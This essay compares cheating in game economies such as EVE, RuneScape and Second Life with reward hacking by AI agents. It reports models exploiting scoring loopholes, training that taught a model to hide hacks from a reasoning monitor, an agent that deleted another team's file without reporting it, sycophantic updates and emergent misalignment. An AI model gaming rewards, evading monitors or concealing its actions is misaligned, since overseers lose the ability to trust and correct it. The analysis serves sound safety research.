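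A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. Any other plan earns half a unit, or a full unit if it beats the best score so far. It can also earn up to one more unit for ranking highly on points among the six plans written in that round, so the best of six poor plans still gets a good reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write plans like those that did better than the group's average. Closing a high-scoring loophole therefore doesn't remove the incentive to search for others, and the model moves on to whatever now scores best.

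After ten rounds, the trained model's plans exploited weaknesses that 61.25% of the removed amendments had closed. The same model without any training reached 53.75% when it wrote an equal number of plans, so training added only 7.5 percentage points.

The trained model may have already known many of the loopholes, because the researchers took them from news reports, forums and policy documents, which language models also learn from. In the drug patent system, its first patches followed the order of real reforms in 2003 and 2013, and later ones were proposals that Congress has not passed. A model could produce that sequence by reasoning about the rules or by remembering what people have written about them.

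The invented systems provide a check, since the model can't have read about them.

| Amendments or planted loopholes matched | Real rules | Invented, realistic | Invented, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, repeated attempts | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Untrained model, evolving its best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Trained model | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training on the invented systems did no better than the best untrained method, which is some evidence that the advantage on real rules came from memory. But a model trained only on the real rules matched over 15 percentage points more on the invented systems than a model trained on them directly, so it seems to have learned something general about finding loopholes. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best of several stages of training.

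The models' own safeguards made little difference. A model often refused when the researchers asked it to "hack this system", but almost never refused when they asked it to score as many points as possible. When asked afterwards to judge its own plans, it classified only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. Making every scoring penalty 20 times larger delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found.

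### Patching for 100 rounds

The researchers extended five of the real systems to 100 rounds to see whether patching would eventually close all the loopholes. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes. It found 65 in the airline rules, 64 in the drug patent rules and only 12 in the NBA salary cap. Many later plans reworded an old trick to comply with the latest patch. According to Liu and colleagues, the patches often banned the visible way of scoring points without fixing the underlying weakness. CCP avoided this when it fixed the starbase bug by making the control tower check every reactor.

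The patches had some effect. In the last round, none of the six plans passed in four of the five systems, and one in six passed in the airline system. Six plans are too few to show that a system had become safe, and dozens of patches may have ruled out harmless plans. The same AI model wrote all the patches, so a skilled human lawyer or game designer might have needed fewer.

### When AI models keep the score

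Gemini simulated the consequences of each plan and afterwards checked whether the plan matched a real amendment. If the simulation contained mistakes, the model could have earned its reward by exploiting them instead of the rules. Mistakes in the matching would distort the 61.25% figure but could not affect the training.

The researchers checked 100 of the matches against people's judgements, and Gemini agreed on 93, more than the 83 on which the first two people agreed with each other. A more basic problem is that one broad plan can match many amendments. A single airline plan matched nine of the ten by combining advice about hidden-city tickets (getting off at a stopover because the longer journey is cheaper), hand luggage, fuel surcharges and frequent-flyer accounts. The percentages therefore measure the share of amendments the plans covered, not how many separate discoveries the model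 made.

People also accepted Gemini's reading of the plans in about 90% of their judgements. They didn't see the points that followed, so this check can't show whether a scheme would have saved a traveller money or got a drug company another year of sales.

Finally, the researchers showed the model pairs of plans and asked which one Gemini would score higher. The model was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing, and they took this as evidence that it had not learned to exploit Gemini's preferences. This evidence is fairly weak, because training can teach a model to produce something that scores well without teaching it to explain or predict the score, much as OpenAI's racing boat learned to circle the lagoon.

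### Training on live players

None of these experiments trained a model on ratings from live players in a persistent world, where people remember favours and can agree to rate one another highly, as they did in Second Life. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) came fairly close. Its agents learned from people's judgements of two-player interactions in a simulated 3D world, and in some tests they succeeded more often than the average human player. But people judged separate episodes, so the agents had no lasting reputation to build or exploit.

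A much older experiment did use a lasting world, the text-only LambdaMOO, which opened in 1990. A program called Cobot ran in its main living room. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Cobot as the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment in such a world. Every few minutes, it chose one of nine types of action, such as raising a topic, introducing two people or staying silent. Anyone present could reward or punish it, and it also counted a hug as mild approval and a spank as mild disapproval. In five months it received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, according to *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues.

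A handful of people did much of Cobot's training. Cobot learned the preferences of users who had clear ones, and behaved differently when its most dedicated trainers were in the room. But *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) concluded that average reward was a poor measure of its success, because people got bored with things they had once liked and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback.

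An agent that tries to maximise good ratings may have an incentive to keep users wanting something, because satisfied users may give it fewer good ratings. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* summarises an experiment in which researchers made an agent perform worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. The trainer responded with more feedback, although the agent's performance suffered. The researchers had programmed that behaviour, but a capable agent might learn it.

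The players also began to compete for Cobot's approval. It kept statistics on who interacted with whom and listed its favourite "playmates", and one user boasted that they had worked hard to overtake a rival on the list. Cobot had few ways to manipulate the players, because it had nine types of action and no currency to spend. It could learn that someone enjoyed talking about sport, but it couldn't learn to lie about a booking, sell a good rating or offer to exchange one.

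## Which safeguards worked in the games, and which carry over to AI agents

Game operators have tried to stop cheating by changing six things: the measure they base rewards on, how they pay rewards out, players' ability to trade or cash out, the cost of a new account, the risk of detection and punishment, and the reward for reporting a flaw.

| What changed | Case | Observed effect | Strength of evidence | Side effect |
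|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | EVE corrected the prices behind its loyalty points, 2012 | The exploit came back by 2023, probably after somebody removed the fix | Fairly strong | Apparently interfered with other features |
| Measure | Roblox began paying for visits by users who spend money, 2025 | Bots became more expensive to run | Arithmetic only | Users who spend nothing earn creators no daily reward |
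| Payout | Second Life stopped paying for visitors, 2006 | Owners kept buying visitors to rise in search results | Fairly strong that this wasn't enough | Small venues lost income |
| Payout | Steam delayed trading cards, 2017 | Makers of fake games moved on to achievements | Moderate, indirect | Players of small games had to wait |
| Trade | RuneScape limited unequal trades, 2007 to 2011 | Gold selling fell, then rose when the limits ended | Fairly strong on direction, weak on size | No large gifts, no old-style Wilderness combat |
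| Trade | Diablo III bound its best items to accounts, 2014 | Sellers lost their delivery route, but bots remained | Strong on delivery, weak on bot numbers | Almost no trade |
| Cashing out | RuneScape sold Bonds, from 2013 | Illicit trades fell 61% in a week, but sellers survived in Old School | Weak | Players could legally buy success |
| Cost of an identity | RuneScape limited gifts from new free accounts, 2011 | Bots recovered within a year | Fairly strong that this wasn't enough | Newcomers could give little away |
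| Detection | RuneScape's mass ban, 2011 | Activity fell 60%, and bots recovered within a year | Fairly strong | The game looked emptier |
| Detection | RuneScape's enforcement, 2025 and 2026 | Hunting grounds emptied and prices rose | Fairly strong, but not for any single measure | High prices tempt bots back |
| Punishment | Diablo III traced duplicated gold, 2013 | Blizzard recovered over 85% | Moderate, Blizzard's own figure | Auction houses closed for about five days |
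| Reporting | EVE paid for reports of flaws, from 2011 | One quick report of a leak, one late report of a lucrative exploit | Weak | Players could profit first and report later |

### Which effects are well established

The evidence is strongest for RuneScape's trade limits, because Jagex imposed them and later removed them. EVE's loyalty points have a similar history. Players used the same trick before CCP's correction and again after the correction was probably no longer in place. Market prices provided the most useful evidence about RuneScape's recent enforcement.

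When a fix makes a cheat impossible, nobody has to estimate how many people it deterred. Some of CCP's fixes in EVE did this. Once control towers checked every reactor, none could run without inputs, and once the largest ships could dock, their buyers no longer needed a broker.

For many other safeguards, the evidence that they work is what operators or players believe. Riot reported a sharp fall in complaints of verbal abuse just after it introduced Honor in League of Legends, but its own later review found the system almost useless against abuse. That is a good reason to distrust Jagex's first-week figures for Bonds, as well as an AI developer's early results from a new training method. Counter-Strike's secret Trust Factor and the blacklists of dishonest bankers in EVE may do some good, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

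Most of the changes with lasting effects applied to everybody, so the operator didn't have to work out who was cheating. Examples are the trade limits and Riot's decision to switch off chat between opponents by default. But such rules take something away from honest players too. Bans don't harm most honest players, but the operator has to keep issuing them.

### Where AI agents differ from players

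Limits on trade and cashing out work by keeping gold farmers from their customers. They are less useful for AI agents, because an agent trained to collect coins has no customers unless its owner runs it for profit, as a gold farmer would. Choosing the right measure matters more for AI agents than for players. Most players also want to enjoy the game or keep their friends, which limits how far they will go for coins. Training gives a model no such limits unless its developers put them into the reward or taught them earlier.

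An AI agent can repeat an exploit much faster than a person can, which strengthens the case for automatic limits over later review. Suppose an exploit earns $50 each time and the operator takes two weeks to notice it, about as long as EVE's loyalty-point exploit lasted. A person who uses it 20 times a day makes $14,000. An agent that uses it 20 times a minute, day and night, makes about $20 million. If the operator had capped earnings at $1,000 a day, the agent would also have made only $14,000.

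The number of copies of a model matters because they share its habits. Players usually find an exploit in small groups and keep it secret, whereas thousands of copies could find the same one on the same day, so even a rare habit can harm many people. The safety firm Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and counted how often they tampered with the scoring, defeated the purpose of the task or crossed a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would include 8,000 cases of cheating. In one test, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Copies are easier for an operator to detect, however, because their accounts behave alike.

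The threat of a ban deters AI agents less than it deters players. A RuneScape player may lose a character built up over ten years, but the owner of a banned agent can start another copy. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, do take punishment into account, but perhaps only while they expect enforcement. Penalising owners is more promising because they have money and accounts to lose. The nearest equivalent in the games is Jagex's penalties for people who buy gold.

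The most important difference is that a developer can use training to change a model's habits before releasing it, whereas Jagex can't change its players' characters. The gap between Astra and Flash is far too large to be chance and suggests that training choices matter a lot, although the two models also differ in other ways. A developer can also put the same agent into the same situation a thousand times, apply a safeguard in a random half of the runs, and compare the results, which no game operator can do with players. This makes the lessons from games more useful, because developers can test whether they hold for agents.

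Training also has a danger with no clear parallel among players. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe a 2025 finding by Anthropic that language models which discovered reward hacks while training on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated situations. A loophole missed in training could affect everything the model does later, whereas one missed in a game costs the operator some currency. Developers therefore have more reason than game designers to find loopholes in advance.

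A company that runs a marketplace for other people's agents doesn't control how those agents are trained. It is in much the same position as Jagex and has to rely on the rules of the marketplace.

### What an AI developer could do

A developer can cap a training reward at about the best result that honest work could produce. Suppose honest runs of a simulated shop earn up to $15,000, and a pricing bug allows one run to reach $1 million. With a cap of $15,000, a run that exploits the bug earns no more reward than the best honest run. Exploiting the bug might still be the easiest way to reach the cap, and small lies that keep earnings within the honest range would still raise the reward. Capping is an analogy from the games, where the closest match was a player's proposal to cap EVE's loyalty points.

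Caps can also limit what a finished agent may spend. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes sorting agents into tiers by how well they withstand deliberate attempts to break them, with the weakest result determining the tier. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on three tests would get the permissions for 0.3, because its average of 0.67 would hide the weakness. Baxi proves that this limits the possible losses, but the proof depends on the quality of the tests. The limit would also have to apply to each owner's agents combined, because a hundred copies with a $1,000 limit each can lose $100,000 in total.

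Steam withheld a game's trading cards until it had evidence that the game had real customers. By analogy, a chatbot developer could wait a week before asking users to rate advice, when some of them would know whether it had worked. This would address the short-term feedback that OpenAI blamed for its sycophantic GPT-4o update, although fewer people would answer.

Reversal has already worked on an AI model, when OpenAI dealt with that update by restoring the previous version. Blizzard rejected a rollback for Diablo III because honest players would have lost their progress, whereas an AI developer loses only the update's other improvements. But restoring an old model doesn't undo what the new one did, and nobody could take back the emails that Qwen 3.8 sent to strangers when it had to make money. For agents that handle payments, escrow is the better analogy, because a third party holds the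 money until somebody has checked the work.

Preventing players from setting their own scores is harder than it sounds. A developer can store the tests for a coding task where the agent can't edit them, and can value an agent's goods using only trades between unrelated parties. Ratings are harder to protect, because a model that can't change a rating may still influence the person who gives it. Meta's chatbot influenced its raters by learning to say goodbye. AI experiments have demonstrated this problem several times, but the remedy of using prices from trades between unrelated parties comes from EVE.

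Weighting raters also carries over to AI mostly by analogy. A developer could give more weight to people who do well on questions with known answers, and could treat accounts that always vote alike as one person, much as Riot discounted Honor from frequent partners. Neither would have protected the vulnerable 2% of users in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, because those users sincerely liked the harmful advice. To notice them, a developer would have to examine results for small groups as well as the average. The researchers did test a related safeguard on AI, removing harmful conversations from the training data, but it only partly worked.

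Separate audits have more direct support. The player bank EBANK had an auditor who was also a director, and OpenAI judged its GPT-4o update partly by the same kind of ratings it used in training. Gray Swan's tests avoid that conflict because the firm doesn't train the models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, asked whether the low cheating rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models mean the end of reward hacking. These rates are encouraging, but they only cover the tested scenarios, and developers who know the scenarios can train for them. An auditor should therefore keep some scenarios private. Audits can clearly measure cheating in AI models, but it is less clear whether they also reduce it.

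Isolated worlds are already in use. An agent on the RS-SDK project's RuneScape-style server can't take gold from Jagex's customers, whatever it learns to do, because the server is separate from Jagex's game. Isolation is less reliable for predicting how an agent will behave elsewhere, because models such as Claude Fable 5.2 may recognise that they are in a test.

A developer could also reward an agent as much for reporting a loophole as for exploiting it. With that incentive, the five players who exploited EVE's loyalty points might have reported the problem on the first day. But an agent that writes code could create flaws to report, so the developer should reward only reports of flaws that already existed. This is another analogy, and CCP's reward scheme is weak evidence for it.

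### The danger of training against a detector

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and they sometimes openly describe a plan to cheat. If developers reduce the reward whenever a detector finds such a plan in the reasoning, the model can score better by cheating without mentioning it.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a task's tests and loses 1 point if the detector catches it cheating.

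| | Passes the tests | Gets caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Cheating and describing the plan | 90% | 95% | −0.05 |
| Cheating without describing it | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |

The penalty makes open cheating a bad choice, but silent cheating still earns twice as much as honest work. To make honesty the best choice, the developer would have to raise the penalty above 5 points or catch silent cheating more often. A bigger penalty also takes more points from honest work that is wrongly flagged, so the model would learn to avoid whatever honest behaviour tends to set off the detector.

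Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes evidence of this from a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

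If those features are a good guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while hacks it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

Google also examined a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. The model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of that run as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, because reinforcement learning can increase hacking by itself.

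Bot developers adapted to Jagex's detection in a similar way, but they had to work out what had given them away. An AI agent can adapt in training without anyone working this out, because cheats that escape the penalty earn more reward and training makes them more common.

The safer use of a detector is to find out what went wrong. When it catches a model exploiting a faulty test, the developer can repair the test, as CCP repaired the control towers, without training on the model's reasoning. Some risk remains if the developer also uses the detector to choose which version to release. If they train 20 versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms, that version may be the most honest, or it may cheat in ways the detector misses. Checking it with a second detection method that wasn't used to choose it would help to show which.

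### Testing an economy with simulated players

Developers and game designers could look for loopholes in advance by filling a copy of the economy with simulated players. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, point out that a live game can't show what would have happened under a different policy. They used records from a NetEase game to sort players into types, had GPT-4 write a description of each type, and gave the descriptions to AI agents that could gather materials, trade at auction and bargain with one another in public or private messages. The agents began to specialise in different roles, and prices moved roughly as supply and demand would predict.

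That test is easy to pass, since a language model's training data includes a great deal about supply and demand. In *Beyond Playtesting*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used a harder one. They trained a small model on the records of a shooting game in which players fight for equipment and trade it, then tested how well it predicted which of four actions real players would take next. The model was right 38.69% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing "battle".

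The comparison is a little unfair, because a simulation in which everyone fights all day would be useless. The model did better than choosing at random in the correct proportions, which would have been right about 33% of the time, so it had learned something about individual players, though not much.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a real change to the game, in which the developer opened an official market. Before then, players had been swapping items informally, which often led to fraud. In the simulation, informal trades fell from 27.4% of all actions to 1.5%. The paper gives no figure for the real game, so we can't tell whether the simulated drop was the right size. The simulated players also seem to buy too often. After the change, purchases made up 61.4% of their actions, compared with 31.3% in the records of real players, although those records may come from a different period.

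The larger problem for finding exploits is that Zhang and colleagues simulated five types of player, including novices, casual players and rich experts, but no gold farmers. Simulated customers with no reason to avoid an official market will use it. In Old School RuneScape, illicit sellers were still in business years after Jagex introduced Bonds, because they charged less than the official market.

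An agent that imitates typical players is also unlikely to do what only five EVE players thought of doing. Designers who want to find exploits need agents that try to get as rich as possible, as Stephens and Exton proposed. They need to run these agents on the game's actual code, because a simplified market would not have contained the number that overflowed in Diablo III.

Designers could check such a search by hiding a known flaw in the economy, such as a disguised version of EVE's loyalty-point formula, and seeing whether the agents find it. SocioHack did something similar with written rules. In its invented systems, the models found 44% to 61% of the planted loopholes. If an economy has four flaws and a search has a 60% chance of finding each one independently, it will find all four only 13% of the time. Simulated players are therefore useful for finding flaws, but a search that finds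 none is weak evidence that the economy is safe.

### Separate markets for AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect AI agents to trade with one another in huge numbers, faster than people can supervise, and worry about something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. They suggest giving agents their own markets, possibly with their own currencies, so that a failure there would spread less easily to everyone else. They would keep some connection to the outside world, because a fully sealed market would be useless. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly proposes that operators define, monitor and control every channel between the market and the outside world. The paper notes that making the market safer also makes it less useful.

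MMOs have tested part of this idea for decades, because each has its own currency. These currencies did not stay separate from real money for long. Players were selling Ultima Online gold on eBay by 1999, although nobody had designed it to be worth dollars. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents might exchange their currency for computing power or real money, so it would have value outside their own economy from the start.

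The exchange therefore needs limits, and RuneScape's trade limits are reasonable evidence that restricting transfers discourages illicit trade. Suppose each person can withdraw $100 a day. A thief who has stolen $10 million would need 100,000 people to withdraw it all in one day. If the limit applied to each agent instead, the thief would need 100,000 agents, which could be much easier to get. A limit also traps honest people's money in a crisis, as happened to customers of the Second Life bank Ginko when it restricted withdrawals.

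Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, a credential showing that each account belongs to a different person. Some systems require other people to vouch for the user, and others scan the user's iris. This would make alternate accounts much more expensive. But people can lend or sell their credentials, and gold farmers in Aion used stolen accounts when they needed more. If renting a credential costs $20 and each extra account brings in $50, the fraud is still profitable.

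The proposal also includes digital records of an agent's past conduct, such as completed sales, which the issuer signs so that nobody can alter them. The signature proves who issued a record, but not that the sale was genuine. Two agents with the same owner could collect valid records by selling each other worthless goods, much as EVE players bought implants from themselves. Genuine records can mislead too, since the customers who praised the Ponzi scheme Phaser Inc. really had received their interest. A buyer should give little weight to a hundred $5 sales when deciding whether to trust an agent with $50,000.

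Software would monitor the market and could briefly freeze an account or transaction, and people would review only the difficult cases. This suits the speed of AI agents better than Jagex's delayed bot bans. It would also need a quick appeals process, because an honest business could lose customers while its agent is frozen.

Reversing a theft might be harder in a market of AI agents than in a game. CCP could take back loyalty points because it controlled the database. Tomašev and colleagues want records that nobody can alter and identities that do not depend on a central authority. Those records would give investigators excellent evidence, but somebody would still need the power to return stolen money without the thief's consent. Market designers should decide who has that power before the market opens.

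All of this is still a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity supply. That is sensible, but a small trial may look safe only because there is little to steal. Players used EVE's starbase bug on a small scale for years and expanded only when the price of the materials rose. Organisers could address this by paying outsiders to attack the trial market, offering about as much as a thief could make once the market had grown.
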